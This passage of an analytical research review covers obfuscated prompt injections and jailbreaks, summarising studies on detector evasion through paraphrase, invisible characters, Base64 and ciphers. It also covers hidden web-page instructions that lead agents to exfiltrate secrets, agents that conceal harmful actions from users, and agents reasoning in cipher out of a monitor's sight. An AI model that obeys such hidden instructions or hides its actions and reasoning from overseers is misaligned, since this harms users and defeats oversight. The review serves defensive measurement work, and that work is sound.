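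The limits also apply only if both rates describe the same attacks. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) tested more than 1,400 adversarial prompts on GPT-4, Claude 2 and two open models. For encoded or otherwise obfuscated prompts, it reports a detection rate of 21.3% and an attack success rate of 76.2%. These rates suggest that nearly four in five of these prompts evade detection and about three-quarters work.

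Pathade doesn't name the detector behind the 21.3%. The paper describes tests with three defences, but Pathade applied these to the models' outputs and retested only a subset of the jailbreaks that had already succeeded. If the 21.3% comes from those tests, it is a detection rate among working attacks, while the 76.2% is a success rate among all obfuscated ones. The two figures can't be combined into an end-to-end rate. Pathade also gives no success rate for the same requests in plain form, so readers can't tell whether obfuscation made them weaker.

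### Rewriting attacks until the detector passes them

The Qwen experiment also tested whether attacks still worked after being altered to evade the detectors. This test measures payload degradation.

The test used 91 of the injections, 13 from each category. For each one, a language model wrote four paraphrases that were supposed to keep the instruction but sound like ordinary prose. The researcher scored the original and its paraphrases with two detectors, Prompt Guard 2 86M and Protect AI v2, and kept the lowest-scoring version for each detector. The researcher then ran both sets of texts on Qwen2.5-3B and judged success the same way as before.

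| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evasion rate, original attacks | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Evasion rate, rewritten attacks | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Attack success rate, original | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Attack success rate, rewritten | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| End-to-end success rate, rewritten | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Rewriting attacks to evade Prompt Guard raised their evasion rate by about 40 percentage points but lowered their success rate by 23 points. Rewriting them to evade Protect AI v2 lowered their success rate by 19 points. These drops amount to between half and three-fifths of the original success rates. A test of the detector alone would have shown Prompt Guard missing almost all the rewritten attacks, although only 14 of the 91 both evaded it and worked on the target model.

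The researcher reports that roughly one injection in six can be rewritten into a working exploit that the detector passes. Even so, an attacker who rewrote every injection this way would probably have done worse than one who changed nothing, since many of the original attacks already evaded the detectors and some of those worked. Of the 210 originals, 23% both evaded Prompt Guard 2 86M and worked on the target model, and 29% did so with Protect AI v2. The rates for the rewritten attacks on the same model were 15% and 16%. The comparison is rough because the samples are different and the smaller one is imprecise.

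The researcher rewrote the attacks with one fixed prompt and only four attempts per attack, and regards the result as a lower limit on what this type of attack can achieve. A more careful attacker would rewrite only the attacks that the detector caught. They could also test each paraphrase on the target model and keep those that still worked, as searches that use feedback from both the detector and the target model do.

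The researcher thinks the rewritten attacks failed so often because making an instruction sound innocuous to the detector also softens it for the target model. The selection method may have added to the effect. The search keeps the paraphrase with the lowest detector score, and a paraphrase that has accidentally lost the instruction altogether should score very low. Without a separate check that each paraphrase still contained the same instruction, we can't tell how many failures were attacks the model ignored and how many were paraphrases that no longer contained an attack.

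The loss varied by category, though the figures are rough because each category had only 13 attacks. All 13 emoji attacks worked before rewriting. After rewriting, nine both passed Protect AI v2 and worked, making up more than half of all end-to-end successes against that detector. Only four both passed Prompt Guard and worked. Attacks involving misinformation, reversed text and ciphers rarely worked before rewriting, and none succeeded end to end afterward.

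How much a payload degraded therefore depended on the payload and on the detector that guided the rewriting. The average of about 20 points applies to this mix of attacks, this rewriting method and a 3-billion-parameter target model.

### A robot that reads its instructions from labels

Altered payloads that get past a filter can have very different effects from one another. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) simulated a robot that reads text on objects through a camera and passes it to a language model, which decides where the robot should drive. An attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B instead of zone A. The filter first checked for suspicious keywords and patterns, and blocked any message that named both zones. It sent other suspicious messages to a second language model to judge.

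Dorzhiev wrote 19 altered payloads and tested each one 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B controlling the robot. The filter blocked 14 of them. One that got through used synonyms missing from the keyword list, and the robot obeyed it in all 30 runs. Another split the command into separate letters and worked in 28. A third misspelled the destination and imitated a system message. It passed the filter, but the robot ignored it and drove to zone A in all 30 runs.

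The two remaining payloads that passed are harder to interpret. One uses invisible spacing and the other a character that reverses text direction, and Dorzhiev suggests that the model's tokenizer neutralised the second. But the appendix lists both as the robot's legitimate command followed by special characters, with no instruction to go to zone B. If that is the full text, neither payload contained a malicious instruction, so these are not failed attacks.

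The paper's "bypass rate" of 10.2% (58 of 570 runs) counts runs in which the attack passed the filter and moved the robot to zone B, so this report treats it as an end-to-end success rate. The five payloads that passed the filter were used in 150 runs, and 39% of those succeeded. Excluding the two doubtful payloads raises that share to 64%.

The number of runs also makes the result look more precise than it is. Repeating a payload 30 times shows how consistently the model responds to it, but adds little information about other payloads. All 58 successes came from two payloads that worked almost every time. If the 19 payloads were a random sample of possible attacks, two working payloads would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 33%.

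Dorzhiev also tested three unaltered injections without the filter, 100 times each on five models. All three worked every time on Llama 3.3 70B, so the misspelled payload probably failed because of its alterations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always followed two of the injections but never followed the one that openly told the robot to ignore its earlier instructions. A filter that missed that kind of attack would be a serious problem for a robot running Llama 3.3 70B but harmless for one running either of these smaller models.

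Altering a payload can even make it more effective. In 61 of 100 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed a written injection that wrapped its instruction in fake formatting markers. Dorzhiev converted a nearly identical injection to speech and transcribed it with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The transcription mangled the markers and, by the standard measure, got most of the words or their order wrong, yet the attack worked in 29 of 30 runs. Part of the gap comes from 15 written runs that timed out and were counted as failures. Without them, the written version's success rate is about 72%, still well below the spoken version's.

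An earlier evaluation of the same filter measured a bypass rate of 52.6%, compared with 10.2% in the later one. Dorzhiev traced the difference to the earlier evaluation's simplified copy of the filter's first stage, which did not match the version that ran on the robot. Four payloads disguised as business updates had a bypass rate of 100% in the earlier evaluation, but the real filter blocked all of them because they named both zones. If "bypass" meant the same thing in both evaluations, the real filter stopped four attacks that would have worked.

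Test errors can distort results for the target model just as badly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examines a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B and finds that it came largely from payloads that never reached the model and a flawed scoring method. In the corrected test, the rate was 0%. The injected text reached the model in 41 of 43 attacks, but the model never followed it.

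## Whether the model can read an obfuscated instruction and follows it

When a model does not follow an obfuscated instruction, it may have been unable to read it, or it may have read it and declined. Both count as failures in the attack success rate, but the model's reply sometimes shows which happened.

Suppose an attacker obfuscates the "marigold" instruction in the crop report and the detector misses it. The attack can still fail in several ways:

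| What goes wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| The model can't read the instruction | An ordinary summary, perhaps with a remark that part of the report is garbled |
| The model misreads it | A summary that follows some other instruction, such as ending with "margarine" |
| The model treats it as a puzzle | The decoded instruction, written out like a solution but not followed |
| The model treats it as data | A summary which mentions that the report contains an instruction for AI systems |
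| The model recognises and refuses it | A warning or a refusal |
| The model carries it out only in part | "Marigold" somewhere in the summary, but not at the end |

Unreadable and misread instructions lower P(recover), the second factor in the chain. Puzzle-solving, summarising and refusing lower P(obey), and partial completion lowers P(carry out).

An ordinary summary is the hardest reply to interpret, because the model may have been unable to read the instruction or may have understood it and silently ignored it. A refusal can also be ambiguous, since a model might refuse anything that looks encoded, whether or not it can read it.

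### Misreading and refusal

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tried to distinguish failures to understand a request from refusals to help with it. Maddula gave five small open models 300 harmful requests, each in plain English and in six altered forms. A larger model sorted most of the 10,500 replies. A reply was "harmful compliance" if it gave usable help, a "safe response" if the model understood the request but withheld help, and a "comprehension failure" if the model misunderstood. About 0.5% of replies were too empty or garbled to classify. These were direct chat requests rather than injections, so the refusals reflect safety training, but a model also has to understand an injected instruction before it can follow it.

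| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emoji | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Added invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Numbers for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Several changes combined | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

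The models mostly failed to understand requests in Base64. In 343 cases, a model had complied with a request in plain English. None of these requests worked in Base64, and in 299 of the cases the model misunderstood the request. A test that counted only harmful replies would have made Base64 look like a great improvement in safety.

Invisible characters stopped 103 of the 343 from working, but 102 of those got safe responses, so the models could apparently still read the requests and were more likely to refuse them. Maddula also put these requests inside an awkwardly worded question, which may have contributed to the change. Each prompt ran only once, so some replies would have changed by chance.

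Models often wrote that they had decoded a Base64 request and then gave an unrelated answer. Mistral 7B answered a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and a request about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. In an agent, a misreading like this could trigger an action that neither the user nor the attacker wanted.

The number of comprehension failures is probably somewhat overstated. A human annotator checked 29 of them from the three hardest forms and agreed that 19 were comprehension failures. The annotator judged six of the others to be safe responses and two to be harmful compliance, so at least two working attacks had been miscounted as comprehension failures.

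The five models also differed widely. On Base64, the comprehension failure rate was 16% for Gemma 2 9B and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, but over 90% for the other three. A brief refusal counted as a safe response whether or not the model had understood the request, so Gemma's low rate doesn't prove that it could read Base64. Maddula didn't include harmless requests in Base64, which would have helped to settle this.

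A more direct test is to ask the model to write out the hidden text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, did this with 19 kinds of alteration, most of them encodings. Llama 3.1 8B recovered nothing from 12 of them, and Mistral 7B nothing from 14. Zhang and colleagues first scored the answers by exact match, which marked some genuine decodings as failures. Character similarity alone can count failures as successes, because two requests with the same standard phrasing can be 90% similar even if one is missing the harmful part.

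### How tokenization affects reading

A common word usually reaches a model as a single token, and changing one character can break it into several unfamiliar pieces. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that character edits disturbed the token sequence six to ten times as much as word edits, depending on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that already split words into smaller pieces.

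Larger models can read fragmented text well. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. A correct answer suggested that the model had understood the question. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

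A model's ability to read obfuscated text depends on its training as well as its size. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 couldn't write coherent text after reading input split into characters. The ability appeared during instruction fine-tuning.

Extra characters impair models more than fragmentation alone does. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the problems, down from 94.4% without the insertions, but Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Inserting one visible letter after each character did more damage than inserting two, because the tokenizer merged the single letters with their neighbours. This anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token.

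With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of the obfuscated problem before answering in about two-thirds of its replies, though often with errors. It solved 93% of the problems it had reconstructed correctly and 28% of those it had reconstructed wrongly. It also solved a third of the problems for which it wrote out no clean version, so a missing reconstruction doesn't prove that the model failed to read the text.

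Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the extra characters raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. How much a model recovers therefore depends partly on whether its input includes a cue to decode, and an attacker's hidden instruction may come without one.

### Reading without obeying

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave an early explanation of why encoded attacks can work. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a model's safety training doesn't generalise as far as its capabilities, so the model may understand an encoding that its safety training didn't cover.

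A model that understands an encoded request may still not carry it out. *RoguePrompt* (Tafreshian, 2025) reports that 93.40% of jailbreak requests in plain Base64 passed the filter and the models reconstructed 93.29%, but they carried out only 16.83%. Maddula's small models mostly failed to decode Base64, so a low success rate for this encoding can mean either that a model couldn't read the request or that it read the request and didn't carry it out.

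The model also has to treat the injection as an instruction. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes tests in which users asked models to analyse code whose comments contained sensitive phrases with numbers in place of letters. The disguise affected what the models recognised, but the phrases did not lead them to plan any action. The tests were text-only and gave the models no tools, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do with the same comments.

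Even readable injections often fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most successful strategies included faked reasoning and promises of reward or punishment, which a model can read without decoding.

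These percentages include every draft that participants tried, so they understate how well a finished attack can work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had each worked on at least one model, success ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. An obfuscated attack that fails on Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have failed because the model declined it, not because of the obfuscation.

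Detectors can also read an obfuscated prompt without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues examined two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which look for harmful requests rather than injections. They trained a simple probe on plain prompts to recognise harmful content from each classifier's internal activity, then applied it to altered prompts. When the prompts had invisible characters between the letters, the probe detected harmful content in about 8 of 100 harmful prompts that Llama Guard passed as safe, and in about 7 of 100 for WildGuard.

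In the first version of this analysis, the probe seemed to work on 17 of the 19 alterations in one classifier and 12 in the other. But the harmful prompts were longer on average, so the probe could separate them partly by length. It could also recognise particular prompts it had seen in plain form. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for these and other problems, the counts fell to three and four, respectively. The probe also can't show whether the classifier used the information that the probe found. Still, the detector may have read the text in some of the attacks it missed, and retraining could teach it to block them.

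### Invisible instructions and tool access

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested invisible instructions with harmless payloads, so models had no ordinary safety reason to refuse. Each of 30 trivia questions had a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. A model that gave the hidden answer had almost certainly read and obeyed the instruction.

Graves used two families of invisible encoding. One represents each letter as a string of zero-width characters, and the other replaces each letter with a single invisible counterpart. For each encoding there were four conditions:

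- no hint that the question contained anything hidden
- a system prompt saying that certain invisible characters encoded an instruction
- a system prompt that also explained how to decode them
- the same full explanation, with a payload that told the model to ignore its previous instructions

Including an unaltered control version of each question, there were 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 replies.

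A program checked whether each reply contained only the hidden answer, only the visible one, both, or neither. A fifth category covered correct answers to the control questions. Only replies with the hidden answer alone counted as compliance. Replies with both were labeled "partial", which is reasonable for a model that followed the instruction and also answered the user.

The table gives the compliance rate over both encodings and all four conditions.

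| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Tools raised compliance for every model, though barely for GPT-4o-mini. Tools probably helped because programs can decode text much more easily than language models can. In the zero-width encoding, a twelve-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters, which a model without tools has to convert one by one as it generates text. A model with Python can write a few lines of code and get the exact answer. Graves found that compliant replies in the tool condition typically contained such code.

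The same document can therefore be harmless in a chat but effective against an agent. The program's output gives the model the instruction in plain text, and a detector that doesn't screen tool outputs never receives the plain text. The increase in compliance can't be due to the wider range of actions that tools allow, because the payload asked only for a different answer, which every model could give without tools.

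However, in three of the four conditions the model received a hint that the characters hid an instruction, so the table's averages don't show how often models would comply if an attacker controlled only a document. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without tools and between 0% and 11% with them. With both tools and hints, it reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Graves takes the hinted results to measure what models can decode, and the unhinted results to measure what they decode spontaneously. An attacker who controlled something like a tool description could supply hints. A visible hint inside the document might also work, but the detector could catch it, and Graves didn't test it.

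Compliance also depended on the encoding. With tools and either a partial or a full hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the one-character-per-letter encoding and 48% to 68% of those in the zero-width encoding. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none in the other encoding. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or training data explain the difference between the models. If a tokenizer merges or garbles the characters, even a full explanation of the code won't help, because the model no longer has the original text to decode.

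Reverse CAPTCHA measures decoding and obedience together, so its grades can't show whether a model that gave only the visible answer failed to decode the hidden instruction or decoded it and ignored it. Separating the two would require asking the same models to write out the hidden text.

Forceful wording probably didn't make Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to follow a payload. Sonnet followed 59.6% of the payloads that told it to ignore previous instructions and 43.7% of the politer ones, and Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have triggered stronger instruction-following. But the forceful payloads always came with full decoding rules, while about a third of the polite ones came with no hint and almost never worked. If each condition had about the same number of runs, Sonnet followed more than 60% of the polite payloads that came with a hint. For Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, the forceful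 wording lowered compliance even though it always came with decoding rules, which suggests that these models sometimes decoded the instruction and then rejected it.

### Obfuscated instructions in a working agent

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic payload. The agent could search the web and read a fictional company's knowledge base. A web page contained a hidden instruction to look up a secret and send it to the attacker's server. The researchers ran 89 attack templates, each in plain form and in 11 altered versions, on more than two dozen models without a detector.

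The plain versions worked best, with a success rate of just over 12% across all models, and success fell as the alterations became heavier. Several models never sent the secret, while Grok 4 sent it in 72.4% of runs. Since only one version in twelve was plain, Grok 4 must have followed at least about 70% of the altered ones, so most of the alterations can't have hindered it much.

Rall and colleagues conclude that even small models now reliably detect Base64, whereas no model could decode binary. Their measure of success can't show that the attacks failed for these different reasons, because the server recorded only whether the secret arrived. The secret would be missing if the model refused the instruction, failed to read it, or found the secret but made a mistake when sending it. Distinguishing these cases would require the agent's replies and tool calls.

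Partial completion matters most when a payload contains more than one instruction. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but met the other criteria in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action much less often, and met the other criteria in about a quarter of those cases. Counting the action alone as success would have roughly doubled the attack success rate for Gemini and quadrupled it for Claude. Obfuscation could widen this gap, since a model might decode the requested action but miss the instruction to conceal it.

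## How much obfuscation reduces a model's performance

A model can read an obfuscated request and try to carry it out, but do a worse job than it would have done with the same request in plain language. In research on jailbreaks, this loss is called the jailbreak tax. Researchers usually measure it with questions that have known answers, as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

relative loss = (plain accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / plain accuracy

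If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked plainly and 60 when the same questions are asked through a jailbreak, its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, or 25%. For a model that starts at 40 correct answers, the same 20-point drop is a 50% loss.

Guessing limits how large the loss can get on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that can't read the question should still get about 25 of 100 right. For the model that normally gets 80, that is a loss of 69%. A loss near 70% can therefore mean that the jailbreak left the model with almost no useful ability.

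### Separating lost ability from refusal

A poor answer to a harmful question is hard to interpret. The jailbreak may have made the model less able to answer, or safety training may have made the model withhold information. The quality of the answer is also hard to judge, since few people can tell whether bomb instructions would work. Researchers get around these problems by using a model that doesn't refuse, or by asking harmless questions that any model should answer.

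*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) responded to papers that counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. One such paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a grader that gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases had overrated jailbroken answers by 0.48 on average, compared with human judges.

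They then applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful questions and gave the modified questions to Dolphin, a model whose developer had undone its safety training. In a second experiment, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at stopping ordinary models from refusing tended to lower the quality of the answers.

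The second experiment relies on GPT-4o never refusing a harmless question. But a harmless question can look suspicious inside a jailbreak, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer. The Dolphin experiment largely avoids this problem, and its similar result makes the finding more convincing.

### Losses of up to 91%

If a model is already willing to answer a question, a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions about biology and maths. In some tests they banned the topic in the system prompt, and in others they fine-tuned the model to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used another model to reword maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that Claude's own safety training made it refuse.

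Unfamiliar wording could make a problem harder even without a jailbreak. To check for this, the researchers wrote a second version of each problem, about harmless but unusual subjects such as unicorns, and kept only the problems whose second version the target model could solve.

The jailbreak tax formula uses accuracy on only the questions the jailbroken model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after a jailbreak it answers only 50 and gets 40 right. Its accuracy on those 50 is still 80%, so the tax is zero, even though the model gives half as many correct answers. This isolates ability well, but an attacker would also care about the 50 unanswered questions.

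The drop in accuracy depended mainly on the attack. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, reduced accuracy on primary-school maths by 91%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only a little. Overriding the ban in the system prompt didn't reduce it at all, so the ban itself can't have caused the losses. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

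Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. On the biology questions, for example, PAIR and fine-tuning worked about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The loss wasn't consistently larger on harder maths problems either. PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and an even larger share on primary-school ones.

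PAIR was also one of the most effective jailbreaks in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Those tests used different models and questions, and they also graded answers differently. An answer can be specific and convincing even when its arithmetic is wrong, and only a test with known answers reliably detects such errors.

### Stronger Claude models lost less

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The strongest model, Opus 4.6, was run both in its standard setup and at maximum reasoning effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which here means any encoding of the request. The other nine use methods such as role play, false instructions or added strings of text. Most came from experienced testers who had been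 attacking deployed safeguards.

The models answered five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak and for the plain questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to answer immediately, to reason first or to decode the text first, and kept the best score. Using the same procedure for both makes the comparison fair. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, they calculated accuracy over all the questions, counting refusals as wrong.

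The table shows the average loss in accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the paper's reported accuracies. The question sets are ordered by how much the models' plain scores improve with reasoning, from least to most.

| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | Cloning-Scenarios | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
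| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% in the last row comes from CloningScenarios, a set of long problems about assembling DNA. Without it, the mean loss would be 3.5%. The set also probably has only 33 questions, since every plain score on it is a multiple of 1/33.

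CloningScenarios also shows why a relative loss can mislead. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on the plain questions from 76% to 97%, and its average accuracy under the jailbreaks from 63% to 73%. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25%, even though an attacker would have received more correct answers. On all five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking did better on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

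The losses also varied widely between jailbreaks. Replacing letters with numbers or encoding the question in Base64 or Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance, while a few elaborate ciphers remained hard for every model. Jailbreaks without ciphers generally reduced performance by less than 10% for Sonnet 4 and more capable models. The average over 28 jailbreaks therefore depends on which ones were included, and an attacker who can choose among them may lose much less performance.

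### Why weaker models lost more

Much of the difference seems to come from decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

Stronger models also benefited more from being told to decode. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the prompt that asked for a full decoding first was the best of the ten in 34% of cases, more than any other. For the weaker Haiku 4.5, the prompt that asked for an immediate answer was most often the best, apparently because the model couldn't use the extra instructions.

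Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce performance more (rank correlation 0.69), both among ciphers and among the other jailbreaks. How unusual the text was, as measured by a language model, had no significant relationship with the performance loss. A filter that flags unusual text therefore won't necessarily catch the jailbreaks that leave the model most capable.

The loss was also larger on questions that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding competes with reasoning for the same capacity and that small errors build up over several steps, but they didn't test this. They call the pattern suggestive because there are only five question sets, which also differ in other ways. For instance, CloningScenarios had a higher average loss than GPQA Diamond, although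 reasoning helps less on it. Its questions are so long that the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, and this length may explain its losses better than reasoning does.

### Evasion compared with lost ability

A jailbreak that doesn't reduce the model's performance is still useless to an attacker if a classifier blocks it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured evasion on the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with dangerous biology. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful prompts and counted how many exchanges the classifier let through.

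| Type of jailbreak | Evasion rate | Loss of ability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an optimised attack | 92–100% | under 5% |
| The closest competitor, which uses false instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | near zero | varied |

With the complex ciphers, text that is hard for the classifier to read is also hard for the model, as a defender might hope. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoids this trade-off. The attack leaves the question itself unchanged, and the researchers think this lets the model ignore the rest of the prompt and answer normally. Because the attack doesn't obfuscate the payload, its small effect on performance doesn't show that heavily obfuscated text can still work on the model.

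Versions of this attack that evaded the classifier better didn't reduce the model's performance more, either. Across 135 versions tested on Sonnet 4.5 with GPQA Diamond, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with the performance loss (−0.07). However, only six versions had classifier scores below 0.7, so there is little data on the most evasive ones.

Unlike a prompt-injection detector, the classifier in this experiment scored the model's reply together with the prompt. If a model decodes a cipher incorrectly and gives a harmless reply, the classifier can reasonably let the exchange through, and the test counts this as evasion. The complex ciphers may therefore have evaded the classifier partly because they reduced the model's performance.

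The evasion rates are also imprecise, because each is based on 25 prompts and a single prompt changes the rate by four percentage points. Evasion was measured on harmful prompts and ability on harmless ones. Multiplying the two columns therefore wouldn't give a reliable rate of useful harmful answers.

### Why the studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues found that the performance loss stayed about as large when they moved from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B and 405B versions. Zhu and colleagues found that it shrank clearly from the weakest Claude model to the strongest. This difference has several possible explanations, and neither study can separate them.

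The 2025 study seems to have stopped near the level of ability where the 2026 study began. Its largest Llama model scored 82.8% on plain biology questions from WMDP, while Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 study, scored 82.2%. This comparison is rough because the prompts and the exact selection of questions differed. The performance loss from obfuscation may only start to shrink above this level of ability.

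The attacks also differed in whether they could lose information from the question. A cipher is reversible, so a model that decodes it correctly gets the original question back, and stronger models are better at decoding. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and if the rewrite drops a number from a maths problem, no target model can restore it. Lost information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nikolić and colleagues also tested attacks in which they told the rewriting model to preserve the question's core information, and at least one of these still caused a large drop in performance.

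The choice of measure could matter too. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong. If weaker models more often refused or failed to finish an answer, this would add to the measured losses of those models in that study but not in the 2025 one. They also picked the best of ten prompts for each jailbreak, which may have helped the stronger models more.

Running the 2026 ciphers on the Llama models and PAIR on the Claude models, with the same measure for both, would show which of these differences matters.

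### A longer task, and later models

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with an agent. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. The agent was given 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved calling tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak that doesn't use a cipher.

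When the researchers applied the ciphers in the ordinary way, the agent decoded the instruction once and then did the rest of the task in plain text. A monitor could have read that text, so the researchers then told the agent to think and write in cipher throughout. The agent only partly complied. On average, 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. The 40% therefore partly reflects the difficulty of working in cipher, as opposed to reading an instruction in cipher. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that models reason poorly in ciphers they can translate accurately.

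The main experiment covers only one developer's models, and it uses harmless multiple-choice questions in place of the detailed harmful requests an attacker would make. Most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so much of the data describes attacks that would fail in practice. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other model families, but say this needs testing.

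No published work appears to repeat the experiment on later models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5. These results are based on how often jailbreaks work, so they don't show how much ability a model keeps when one succeeds.

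Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. Anthropic's published draft scale for rating jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is compatible with this advice. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and it is lower if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work. A jailbreak that gives the attacker no new capability gets the lowest rating even if it bypasses every safeguard.

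### What carries over to prompt injection

Stronger models decode more obfuscated text, and this is probably the finding that applies best to prompt injection. A model has to decode an encoded instruction whether it comes from a user or a web page, so an injection that fails because a weak model can't read the cipher may work on that model's successor. The percentages don't carry over to injections, because the tests differ from an injection in several ways.

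In the multiple-choice experiments, the encoded question comes from the user, so the model is supposed to answer it. The drop in performance therefore mainly reflects difficulty decoding the question and working out the answer. It doesn't measure whether the model would obey an encoded instruction in a document.

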